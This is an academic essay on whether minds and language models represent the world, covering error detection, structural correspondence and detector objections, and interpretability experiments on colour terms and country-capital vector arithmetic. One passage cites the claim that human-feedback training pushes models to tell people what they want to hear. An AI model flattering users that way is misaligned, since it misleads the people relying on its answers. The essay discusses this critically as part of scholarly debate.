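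Coherence therefore has to be a fairly good guide to truth, and Gładziejewski (2020), in *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy*, asks whether it is. He extends Bielecka's account into a general principle that minds seek coherence among their representations because coherence tends to make more of them true. He then collects research on perception, the control of movement, memory for past events, and cognitive dissonance in which the search for coherence seems to produce false representations systematically. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A smoker who reads that smoking kills could ease it by deciding that the studies are flawed, which would make her beliefs more coherent but less true. Gładziejewski replies that such counterexamples are only apparent, because the principle is that coherence is a guide to truth all else being equal.

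That defends coherence as a policy, though not every use of it. The smoker is an easy case for Bielecka and Miłkowski. Her error detection worked, because she noticed the conflict, but she then chose the wrong belief to give up. Perception can be harder. When people watch a film of someone saying "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", many hear "da". Their brains seem to resolve the conflict before they can notice it, and so remove the evidence that something was wrong.

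Smeets and Brenner review many situations in which people perceive related attributes as having inconsistent values, and they doubt that perception works towards a consistent internal picture at all. After someone stares at a waterfall, for example, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without getting any higher. If perception leaves such conflicts unresolved, no general coherence check is operating in those cases. But a few local checks are enough for Bielecka and Miłkowski, who accept that keeping a whole web of beliefs coherent would take too much computation.

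They write that in many trained artificial networks, discrepancy detection is often entirely absent because the network no longer changes once it is in use. (Whether the training process detects errors is a separate matter.) But this does not rule out detection, since a network with frozen weights could still compare two readings among its activations, just as the controller with two indicators can detect a disagreement between them without being rewired.

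### Snakes, ropes and salt

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent*, describe a network that could do something like detecting its own errors. They begin with a walker who mistakes a piece of rope for a snake. On their account, her state is supposed to indicate snakes, not ropes, because she could in principle recognise the mistake later. They follow Bickhard here and share his objection that defining content by evolutionary history relies on facts only an outside observer can know.

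The mistake is recognisable because "snake" implies more than the walker can see, such as the ability to move and bite. Representing a snake means inferring hidden properties, which may turn out to be missing. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that the system stores such properties in memory as patterns whose elements belong together. Salt, for instance, has the patterns "looking, white" and "tasting, salty". Each pattern should be either mostly present or mostly absent. A pattern that is only half present is evidence against salt, and so is any sensation that the stored patterns don't account for.

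| What the system senses | What happens to the patterns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, white | One complete, the other absent | Infer salt |
| Looking, white, tasting, salty | Both complete | Keep salt |
| Looking, white, tasting | "Salty" is missing | Drop salt |
| Looking, white, catching fire | An unexpected element | Drop salt |

They simulate a small circuit that works this way for salt and sugar. One kind of error unit responds when an element that should be present is missing, and another responds when an element is present but shouldn't be. The error units inhibit the unit for "salt", so enough contrary evidence switches it off. The simulation shows that quite simple parts can detect errors this way, but it isn't evidence that brains contain such a circuit or that a network trained on some other task would develop one.

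Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya deny that ordinary feed-forward networks, in which signals run straight from input to output, represent anything in this sense. Suppose a network that estimates age from photographs has learned to respond to wrinkles, and it classifies a young face as old because someone has painted wrinkles on it. We call that an error, but the wrinkles were there, and the network had no further expectation about the face that could fail. They make the same objection to some systems that use the rule of probability from predictive coding. An agent that only looks at a red ball or a green ball can "infer" which one it is looking at, but "ball A" is then little more than a label for redness.

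Their diagnosis is persuasive for the red ball, which has no hidden properties as far as the agent is concerned. For the photographs, it holds only if the network represents wrinkles and not age, which a defender of Dretske or Millikan would dispute. If engineers trained and kept the network because it estimated age, then estimating age is arguably its function, and it failed to do that for the painted face.

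### Error without an alarm

Dretske and Millikan would say much the same about the frog. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning whether or not anything in the body detects it, because pumping is what hearts are for. Likewise, if a state in the frog's brain is for indicating flies, it can be wrong even if nothing in the frog detects the error. Dretske focuses on what a state has the function of indicating, and Millikan on the conditions under which the systems that use the state have historically succeeded. Neither account requires those systems to be able to detect errors.

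Bickhard objects that a system's history can affect the present only through the processes it has left behind. If a lion popped into existence this minute, he says, its heart would serve a function although the lion had no ancestors. He prefers to define functions by what keeps a system going, as a flame produces the heat it needs to stay alight. Those who define functions by history can accept that the frog has no access to its past but deny that this matters. A forged banknote is a forgery because of where it was printed, even if nobody could tell by looking at it.

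However, one can reject Bickhard's requirement without defending historical accounts of function. Hacohen has criticised those accounts too, and in *What Are Neural Representations?* (2022) he suggests that, for a neural state, to represent something is to have the function of tracking it. He defines functions broadly as Robert Cummins does, so that a part's function is roughly what it contributes to the capacity that a scientist is trying to explain. Misrepresentation would then depend neither on the system's history nor on its ability to detect errors. The drawback is that a great many things track other things, so the account risks counting too many of them as representations. Bielecka and Miłkowski say that tracking isn't enough for representation, and Ramsey, who doubts that detectors represent, would presumably agree. Their objection supports requiring something more than tracking,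 but error detection is only one candidate.

### Lines that go on looking unequal

Hacohen and Aizawa also argue that the detection condition is too strong, because theories that include it can't accommodate the representations posited to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two horizontal lines have the same length, but the one with fins that splay outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads, even after the viewer has measured both. A natural explanation is that her visual system represents the lines as unequal. That representation is false, but the visual system shows no sign of detecting the error. If detection is necessary for representation, the visual system's state isn't a representation, and the explanation fails.

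Scientists attribute false representations to people without first asking whether the person noticed the error. *Illusory object recognition is either perceptual or cognitive in origin depending on decision confidence* reports experiments in which people judged whether a picture showed a face or a house while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. When participants answered wrongly, their early visual activity still matched the picture, but if they were confident, the pattern later switched to match their answer. The researchers describe the later pattern as reflecting an illusory percept, although a confident participant has presumably not detected any error. The result is also awkward for coherence checking, because the brain had held information that conflicted with the eventual answer. But the method resembles a probe, so it shows what information the activity carried,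 not how the brain used it.

A defender of the detection condition might deny that illusions involve representations. *The Radical Enactivist and Ecological Enterprise of Getting Rid of (or Taming) Perceptual Illusions* (2025) discusses two schools of thought that try to explain perception without representations, and questions whether the notion of an illusion belongs to representational theories. This reply is of little use to Bielecka and Miłkowski, because they want to show that mental representations are real and would have to give up some of the best-known examples.

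A more promising question is which system has to detect the error. A viewer who measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion detects the error, although the lines still look unequal to her. The error is therefore detected if "the system" means the whole person, but not if it means the visual system alone. Bielecka and Miłkowski come close to this point when they say that nobody can normally stop seeing a stick in water as bent. They contrast this with the errors they care about, which a person can fix by correcting the representation. But a person can detect an error without being able to correct it, and Bickhard's premises concern only detection.

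### Every error or only some

The condition also changes with how many errors a system has to detect. There are at least three versions:

- Every error: the system can detect each error it makes.
- Some errors of each kind: for each kind of representation it has, the system can detect some of the errors it makes with that kind.
- Some error somewhere: the system can detect an error in at least one of its representations.

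A persistent illusion refutes the requirement that a system be able to detect every one of its errors, if the system in question is the visual system. If the system is the whole person, the requirement is harder to refute but rules out very little, because somebody could in principle discover almost any mistake. In an example from Bielecka and Miłkowski, a student named Alice waits at a bus stop for a service that the company cancelled the day before. Her false belief explains why she is sitting there even before she learns about the cancellation, and it would explain this equally well if a friend gave her a lift and she never found out. So even if detection contributes to her having a false belief, she doesn't need to actually discover this error to have one.

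No illusion refutes the requirement that a system be able to detect some of its errors, but this requirement is too weak. A zebra finch can tell when its song sounds wrong, but that doesn't make the receptors on its cells representations. Bickhard could not accept the requirement either, because his argument is about whether each particular representation can be true or false for the system.

The most plausible remaining compromise is to require that a system be able to detect some of its errors of each kind. This fits Bickhard's claim that error must be "potentially" detectable, and his argument from learning supports it, since a system that learns a kind of representation from its mistakes must be able to detect some of them. Whether the Müller-Lyer illusion refutes the compromise depends on how finely we divide the kinds. Someone who misjudges the length of a stick by eye, reaches for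 the end and misses can see what went wrong, so vision can detect some errors about length. But if the lengths of lines with fins count as a separate kind, vision may never detect an error of that kind, and this compromise fails too. The broader grouping seems more natural, because the same visual system represents the lines correctly as soon as someone rubs out the fins.

Cummins describes a different sort of stubborn error in *More about Error*. He calls an error "forced" if the system's way of representing things makes it unavoidable. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, can't represent ratios of temperature, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. Similarly, a system that stores every layout as if it were flat must get some distances on a globe wrong. It might still detect that its distances are inconsistent, and on the compromise that would count in its favour even though no adjustment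 within the scheme could correct them all. The Müller-Lyer illusion isn't forced, since the visual system can represent two lines as equal.

None of this affects Gładziejewski's account, since he doesn't treat error detection as necessary, and *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) interprets the wider family of structural accounts the same way. Under the compromise, we could learn fairly little about a neural network from a single unnoticed mistake. A language model might place the library too close to the station and never react to texts that imply otherwise. It can still detect errors in its map of the town if it reacts when a text contradicts where it has placed the harbour. If it never reacts to any contradiction about where things are, it doesn't meet the compromise's standard, though Dretske and Millikan could still say that it misrepresents the town.

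## The view that a correspondence the network uses is enough

On the account Nicholas Shea developed in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a language model could have a map of the town even if it never reacted to any contradiction about where things are. An internal structure represents an outside one if the system uses a correspondence between them and that correspondence helps to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. The structure can still be wrong, and the system may fail because of it, but nothing in the system has to register the failure. Williams applies this account to language models.

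### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

The standard example is the rat's place cells, hippocampal cells whose joint activity matches the distances between places. In several models of route planning, the brain can run these cells "offline" and find a short route by following the strong links between them. This works because strong links join cells for neighbouring places.

Shea contrasts this with an invented case in which neurons differ slightly in hue. Someone might pair neurons with things in the world so that the order of the hues matches some order among those things. But no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the brain doesn't use the match, and the hues represent nothing.

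The account also needs a standard of success, and Shea takes it from the system's history. A behaviour's results count as success if they made the behaviour persist, whether through natural selection, learning from feedback or the behaviour's contribution to the system's own survival. The frog's snapping persisted because it usually brought food, so catching a pellet is a failure, as it is for Dretske and Millikan.

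### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn to connect words to the things they refer to. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by underwater telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the speakers. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" to one. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

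The argument is strongest if a system can represent only things it has had causal contact with. Some philosophers have therefore turned to structural correspondence, since a layout can match an island that the octopus has never visited. Williams thinks this approach faces a similar difficulty. If the tasks a system performs limit what it can represent, and all its tasks have only text as input and output, it's hard to see why its states should represent anything other than text.

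There are also two duller explanations for any match between a model's activations and the world. It may be a coincidence. Or the model may mirror the statistics of text, which themselves mirror the world because people write about the world. Williams therefore asks two questions about a correspondence before counting it as exploited:

- Causal sensitivity: does later processing respond to the relations among the internal states?
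- Success relevance: does the system's success depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world?

The colors of neurons fail the test of causal sensitivity. To show why success relevance matters too, Williams imagines that distances among activation patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances among its activation patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

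### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for a correspondence between language models and human colour perception. They took the 18 most common colour terms from records of 51 people naming 330 colour samples. They placed each term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. Then they recorded the activations that each term produced in three language models, using inputs such as "the skirt is red".

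Eighteen terms make 153 pairs. For each pair, the experimenters worked out how similar the two terms were in the model and how similar the two colours were in CIELAB. They compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (all comparisons)

Each comparison takes two pairs, such as violet with purple and violet with olive, and checks whether the same pair is more similar in both the model and the colour space. Complete agreement gives a score of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The best layer of BERT, a widely used model at the time, scored 0.24 with these controlled sentences, so the two rankings agreed in 62% of comparisons if we ignore ties. The correlations were no longer significant when the experimenters shuffled the colours, so the match is real, though loose.

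Much simpler methods also produced a match. Counts of which words occur within three words of each colour term gave 0.17. FastText, which assigns each word a single fixed vector, gave 0.23. Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models align with the colour space more closely than co-occurrence counts do, but on this measure BERT's best layer scores only slightly higher than fastText, and the average over its layers is only 0.19. They also trained linear probes to predict the colours, and scored each probe by how much better it did on the real colours than on randomly reassigned ones. BERT reached 0.76 and fastText 0.72.

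Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well, which fits the idea that the layout comes from how people use words. This can't settle what the layout represents, though, because a layout learned from descriptions can still be a map.

Abdou and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their study can't settle either of Williams's questions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless count work on colour and direction as evidence that language models meet the structural condition on representation. Their claim is defensible if the condition requires only that the structures match, but on Williams's account a match is only a starting point for further investigation.

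### From Poland to Warsaw

For causal sensitivity, Williams cites *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They gave language models a question about one country's capital, with the answer, and then the same question about another country. Their most detailed results come from GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that is small by today's standards.

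Each layer of a transformer adds vectors to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a prediction. Merullo and colleagues applied this last step after each layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. When the question was about Poland, the top word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The change came from a vector added by layer 19's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention has mixed in information from the others.

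They then tested whether the same vector would work elsewhere. They fed the model a meaningless string that repeated "table mug free China", which makes "China" the likely next word but gives no hint that anyone wants a capital. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish example, "Beijing" rose to the top. In such cases, calling the added vector c,

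Warsaw − Poland ≈ Beijing − China ≈ c

This is a structural correspondence because pairs of vectors that differ by roughly c correspond to pairs of a country and its capital. In an invented two-dimensional example, if Poland is at (2, 1), China is at (6, 2) and c is (0, 3), then Warsaw is at (2, 4) and Beijing is at (6, 5).

The intervention often failed, however. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place to about third in the model's ranking of possible next words, but it became the top word in only about a fifth of cases. Merullo and colleagues used the same method to turn words into their capitalised forms and verbs into the past tense:

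| Task | Right answer became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to capitalised | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which includes work with GPT-J, reports that adding a country-to-capital vector leads the model to continue a sentence about visiting Belarus with "Minsk". A handful of successful examples can't show how often this works. In another experiment, the vector sometimes led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that its training texts rarely mention. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model, although they caution that the best layers for the intervention differ between models. Context may also matter. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept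 and Token Subspaces* (2025) tests similar arithmetic and finds it slightly more accurate for the capitals of common countries when each word stands alone than when it follows "She travelled to".

Williams treats the result as a hint of what causal sensitivity would look like. He supposes, "somewhat speculatively", that the model works out the offset from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland. If so, a relation between two vectors would affect the output, unlike the hue of a neuron. Merullo and colleagues showed that adding a fixed vector often moves a country towards its capital, but not that the model calculates the offset from the example. Their finding is good evidence that the model uses this kind of arithmetic for some countries. It is no evidence that the model also responds to distances between colour terms, and each correspondence has to be tested separately.

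### When Poland moves its capital

Even where the arithmetic works, it might work because the model's layout matches patterns in text rather than the political facts themselves. A layout that captures how "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together would also match the facts, because people mostly write the truth about capitals. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter needs cases where the word patterns don't match the facts. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja".

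Williams proposes adjusting the model's vectors in two ways, one bringing them closer to the actual relations between countries and capitals, and the other bringing them closer to the statistics of the words. Applied to Australia, this might mean shifting the vectors so that adding c leads to Canberra, and in a separate run so that it leads to Sydney. If the model relies on a map of actual capitals, the changes towards the real capitals should improve its performance more over many countries. If it relies on word statistics, the other changes should help more. Williams also discusses experiments that altered models' coordinates for places, but those experiments didn't include this comparison.

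As with the guidebooks that misplaced the library, the result depends on what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is still right if the task is to predict what people will write, because most of them still write "Warsaw".

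Williams uses Shea's historical standard to decide which task a model has. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, and the algorithm reinforces the most likely continuation even if it is false. The model acquires its behavior because its predictions fit the training texts, though true answers may be common in those texts. "Warsaw" therefore still counts as a success for a model with no further training.

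Many chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Raters may look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, so this training discourages false answers because they are false. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of answering truthfully, and by that standard "Warsaw" is a failure once the capital has moved.

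That seems a little hasty. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and in Williams's story most people haven't heard about Kraków, so raters would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Goldstein and Levinstein say, less charitably, that this kind of training pushes models "to tell people what they want to hear". A defender could reply that raters' approval depends on truth often enough for truth to explain the model's habits, much as food explains the frog's. But pre-training depends on truth in a similar way, since people usually write "Warsaw" because it is the capital. The two kinds of training probably differ in degree, and raters who check the model's answers would bring the standard closer to truth.

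A model that predicts text could still have a map of the world. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. It might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Such a model would use a correspondence with the world to produce probable text, so the experimenter would have to ask whether a closer match with the world improves its predictions, even if those predictions are false.

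Williams concludes that having only text to work with doesn't in principle prevent a model from exploiting a correspondence with the world, but that whether any model does so, and for which parts of the world, is an open empirical question. To answer it, researchers would have to find out which internal relations affect later processing, compare the effects of strengthening competing correspondences, and judge success by a standard that suits how the model was trained.

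### Harding's three criteria

Williams's questions concern relations among states. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from information, which even a lone detector can carry. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
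- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

In one of her invented examples, a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. It rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests it has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. The criteria are meant to make that explanation testable.

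Information has a standard mathematical measure, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out in discussing a nearly identical condition:

I = H(property) − H(property | activations)

H is the average uncertainty, here in bits. If nouns and verbs are equally common, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one a word is. If the activations let us identify either kind correctly nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information.

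In practice the experimenter trains a probe. A powerful probe might compute the property itself, so Harding recommends small ones that still succeed. Even a small probe can detect the wrong property. Yetman recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had probably detected a property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

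To measure whether a network uses information about a property, Harding erases that information, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number, while changing as little else as possible. Because the same activations may carry several kinds of information, she also checks that the others remain intact. For example, after the experimenter removes the information about part of speech, a probe for grammatical number should give roughly the same answers as before. If the network's performance drops, that is evidence that it used the erased information. Unchanged performance doesn't rule out use, because the network may have two mechanisms that are each enough for the same output. Yetman compares this to a house hit by lightning during a kitchen fire, where preventing only one of the two would not have saved the house.

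Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads later processing to treat the input as having a property it lacks, whether or not the model detects the error. She defines two interventions for this criterion, "modify" and "correct". In the waltzes example, an experimenter could change the activations so that they indicate a noun and see whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the earlier mistake about the word helps explain why the model rejected the sentence.

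Even a smoke alarm can meet all three criteria, since burnt toast can set it off when there is no fire. Meeting them therefore doesn't show that a network contains a map. An experimenter would also have to show that the relations among the states matter, as Williams requires. This doesn't refute Harding, who offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which adapts Harding's approach to beliefs, treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

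### Maha picks up the children

Yetman also drops that criterion. In his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information to behave robustly, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that some language models have such states and don't only look up answers stored during training.

One of his examples is an experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick (2022). They gave a model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned all the names while preserving the relations among the colours, so that memorised pairs would not help, and the model scored 36%. When they reassigned the names at random, it scored 13%. Compared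 with the first reassignment, the random one removed only the relations, so the model had evidently used them.

However, Yetman doesn't think behaviour like this proves that a representation is present. He imagines Maha, who is driving home by a route she knows when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road until she found the school, or kept turning right in a neighbourhood where that happens to work. Failure would be just as ambiguous, since she could have an accurate map and meet a closed road.

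Language models have shortcuts of the same kind. BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another partly by following the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor paid the lawyer" implies "the lawyer paid the doctor". The rule worked on common tests but failed on one designed to expose it. So although the colour experiment is strong evidence against a simple table of stored answers, showing that a model has a map still requires looking inside it. Yetman accepts this and relies on interventions, including some on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

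Yetman drops misrepresentation because a faulty map can serve perfectly well. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well as one with a perfect map. A driver with an accurate map can also fail if she always holds it the wrong way round. Yetman concludes that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. This is right, but accuracy is still part of the explanation. Once the driver with the faulty map leaves the highway, the map's errors explain why she gets lost, given how she reads it. Shea's defenders could add that a way of reading maps that always led people astray would be unlikely to persist.

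### Errors that nothing registers

If a model's internal layout leads it to name Sydney as Australia's capital, an observer can use the layout to explain the mistake, predict similar ones and perhaps repair the layout. Shea's account allows for all of this without requiring the model to register an error. But it leaves out a part of map use, in which the traveller discovers the error herself. A model that never registers its errors has no reason of its own to check its answer, look for more evidence or change the layout, however often it fails.

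*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online essay critical of this view, argues that to count as a representation, a state must be able to misrepresent "by its own lights", without an interpreter to say what it should have represented. The essay suggests that a language model that predicts the next token well isn't misrepresenting anything by its own lights. Williams can answer that training history fixes the standard of success, whatever an interpreter thinks. Harding's framework is more vulnerable to this objection because it lets the experimenter stipulate the task.

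Even on Williams's account, whether an answer is an error makes no difference to what happens inside the model. Two models could have identical weights even if one was produced by pre-training alone and the other was trained further to give truthful answers. If Poland then moved its capital, both would compute the same activations and answer "Warsaw". Williams would count this as a failure only for the model trained to be truthful, but that difference can't affect what happens next in either model. Shea can accept this, as he accepts that a frog doesn't know its evolutionary history, but Bickhard would say that the error exists only for an observer.

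A corrected answer also does not show that a model has detected an error. Merullo and colleagues found that when the answer already appears in the prompt, the vector arithmetic seems to play no role, and attention probably copies the answer instead. So if a prompt includes the statement that Poland's capital is now Kraków, a model of this kind could answer "Kraków" without comparing that statement with its stored layout, which still maps Poland to Warsaw.

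## The view that internal maps are absent or no different from detectors

Gładziejewski and Shea both treat a map as more than a detector. In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), the philosopher Marco Facchin argues that ordinary detectors can meet every condition Gładziejewski sets for a map. In a later paper, *Neural Representations Unobserved*, he argues that nobody has observed a map-like structure in neural activity. If detectors can meet Gładziejewski's conditions, a language model that meets them may still have no internal maps.

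### A row of thermostats

Suppose a greenhouse has five thermostats in a row on one wall, set to 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees from left to right. Each opens its own roof vent when the air reaches its setting. None of these thermostats is a map, but the row satisfies the standard definition of a structural correspondence. Each thermostat corresponds to its setting, and "is to the left of" corresponds to "is cooler than", because in every pair of thermostats the one on the left has the cooler setting. We didn't have to invent a relation like R* to get this match.

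Facchin makes the argument with a thermostat. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that lengthens as the air warms, so each length corresponds to a temperature and "longer than" corresponds to "hotter than". Other detectors work similarly. The float in a fuel gauge sinks as the tank empties, and the hair in some humidity meters lengthens as the air gets damper. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski report that Morgan (2014) concluded more generally that detectors are structural representations.

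They reply that a thermostat doesn't need the correspondence. If the strip responded to 33 degrees by taking a shape closer to its shape for 17 degrees than to its shape for 34, the thermostat would work as well as before, provided that the new shape still switched the furnace correctly. Likewise, if we shuffled the greenhouse thermostats along the wall but left each one connected to its own vent, the vents would still open at the right temperatures. By contrast, shuffling the dots on a street map would send travellers the wrong way.

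The order of the greenhouse thermostats would matter if each one also lit a lamp and the gardener judged the temperature by how far the lit lamps stretched along the wall. Shuffling the thermostats would then mislead her. So detectors can together form something map-like if whatever uses them depends on how they are arranged.

One might still object that a map affects behaviour only through its own structure, so it's odd to say its similarity to the terrain explains anything. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the map's structure explains what a system does, but explaining why it succeeds also requires the match between map and terrain. If an experimenter alters the map in a rat's brain, the rat will take a different path. Whether it still finds the food depends on the maze too, and if the experimenter rebuilds the maze to suit the altered map, the rat should do as well as before.

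### The order of events

Facchin accepts that a thermostat can ignore many of the relations among its states, but he thinks it depends on their order in time. Suppose the air warms from 17 to 19 to 21 degrees over an hour. The thermostat's strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same intervals. If the state for 21 degrees came second, it would occur while the air was at 19, and the thermostat would respond wrongly. Facchin concludes that every system that relies on a detector exploits at least this correspondence.

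Facchin says the same about vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. Shea had argued that even if higher-pitched calls happened to go with taller predators, the monkeys wouldn't be using that match, because they respond to each call separately. Facchin replies that the order of the calls by pitch must still match the order of the predators by height, or some of the monkeys will die.

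The order of the strip's states does have to match the order of the temperatures, but it's doubtful that anything uses that order. The states can be in the wrong order only if at least one of them occurs at the wrong temperature, and that one mistake is enough to explain the failure. Nothing in the thermostat compares its present state with an earlier one. On a map, by contrast, the distance between two dots can be wrong even though each dot has the right name, and a traveller who relies on that distance will be misled.

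Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suggests that the two sides are "probably talking at cross-purposes", because they mean different things by using a structure. He separates two definitions. Both require a structural correspondence, but they differ in what it has to explain:

- On the weaker definition, it explains how the system succeeds by using its individual states.
- On the stronger definition, it explains how the system succeeds by using those states and the relations among them.

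His example is a cricket that listens for the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in its ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. The cell fires fifty times faster when it is on, and the ultrasound has a frequency 20,000 times higher than the background noise. We can map one ratio to the other, and because the cell is on at the right times, the cricket escapes. The cell therefore meets the weaker definition but not the stronger one, because the cricket has no use for the relation between the two firing rates.

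However, Artiga thinks the weaker definition admits far too much, and he isn't defending maps. He considers several ways to tighten it, for example by requiring that the system be sensitive to relations, that the structure be rich, or that the system be able to use the structure offline. He worries that these requirements might then provide all the explanation, and that the things that meet them might not form a single kind worth studying scientifically. This is a serious problem for a general theory of representation, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a particular network uses the distances between its vectors for places, since the answer would be informative whatever we call the structure.

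### Control from within

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish maps from detectors by what controls their use. Two people might walk to the same address in different ways. One has made the trip many times and just turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and follows satellite navigation. Detectors work like the first walker, whose choices are determined by the surroundings. The second walker's choices depend on what the navigation system computes from its stored map.

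A detector can work this way without touching its target. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to magnetic north and steer the bacteria towards oxygen-free water, which usually lies in that direction. The particles are still only reacting to the magnetic field around them.

Facchin offers a robot as a counterexample. In the 1990s, Harvey and colleagues artificially evolved a neural network that made a robot follow a moving target. When the target was out of sight, the robot spun round to look for it. The search began with a single unit, a touch detector that kept feeding its noisy output back into itself. So a detector started the behaviour internally, while its target was absent.

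The robot shows that control from within isn't enough to make something a map. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski already accept this, and they also require an exploited resemblance. When a rat plans a route offline, for example, the plan should be only as good as the match between the sequence of place cells and a path through the maze. The noise in the robot's touch unit makes the robot move, but in Facchin's description nothing about the noise matches the target's position or movement.

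### A smoke detector that meets all four conditions

A device's success can depend on how well two of its parts match, even when the parts clearly don't represent each other. Facchin points out that a gun's firing pin has to move when the trigger does, and that the worse the two match, the more randomly the gun fires. Few people would conclude that the pin represents the trigger. Gładziejewski can exclude the gun because it has no way to detect an error. Facchin therefore designs a device that he thinks meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions and still represents nothing.

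He starts with a smoke detector on a ceiling. Smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and sounds the alarm. Suppose that fires in this building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which the detector can't sense and which stay near the floor after the fire is out. So an engineer puts a capacitor, which stores electric charge, between the switch and the alarm. It charges while the fire burns, and afterwards it slowly releases the charge and keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge. For instance, a ten-minute fire might leave fumes that take twenty minutes to clear, and enough charge for twenty minutes of ringing.

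| Condition | How the device meets it |
|---|---|
| Structural resemblance | The charge rises and falls as the amount of fumes does |
| Action guidance | The alarm stops too early or too late if the two don't match |
| Decouplability | Nothing in the device has contact with the fumes |
| Error detection | A timer silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire |

Facchin concludes that the capacitor is only a battery that keeps an alarm ringing. We can understand the whole device without mentioning representations, so the four conditions don't meet Ramsey's challenge. He adds that the timer and the heat sensor don't change how the capacitor works, so if it wasn't a representation before the engineer installed them, it's hard to see why it should be one afterwards.

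This is a harder case than the thermostat. Once the fire is out, the capacitor's charge runs down without contact with the fumes, and the alarm stops at the right time only because the charge drains at the same rate as the fumes clear. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that a very similar system, which has no sensors but copes with its surroundings because an internal process simulates them, has representations. So they would have difficulty saying that the capacitor merely reacts.

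Facchin also gives a real example, a robot that Bovet described in 2007. Each of its senses and its motors has a small neural network that compares the signal it receives with the signal predicted by the other networks. The differences drive the robot's motors. In a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to turn towards the side where it had felt a cue, and so found the reward. The robot does detect errors, and it had no contact with the reward at the start of each run. But Facchin's claim that its units exploit a structural correspondence depends on his argument about the order of events. If that argument fails, the example fails too, though the capacitor would still be a problem.

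Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder consider three replies to Facchin in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*. A defender of maps could look for a fifth condition that excludes detectors, but they admit nobody has a candidate. She could also spell out the existing conditions in more detail, or say that representation comes in degrees. A map that lets a rat compare routes it has never taken has far more usable structure than a strip of metal. Finally, she could accept that a few detectors are representations. Lee and Calder note that Facchin had to add a lot to ordinary detectors before they met the conditions, so accepting his examples wouldn't commit anyone to saying that every smoke alarm represents smoke.

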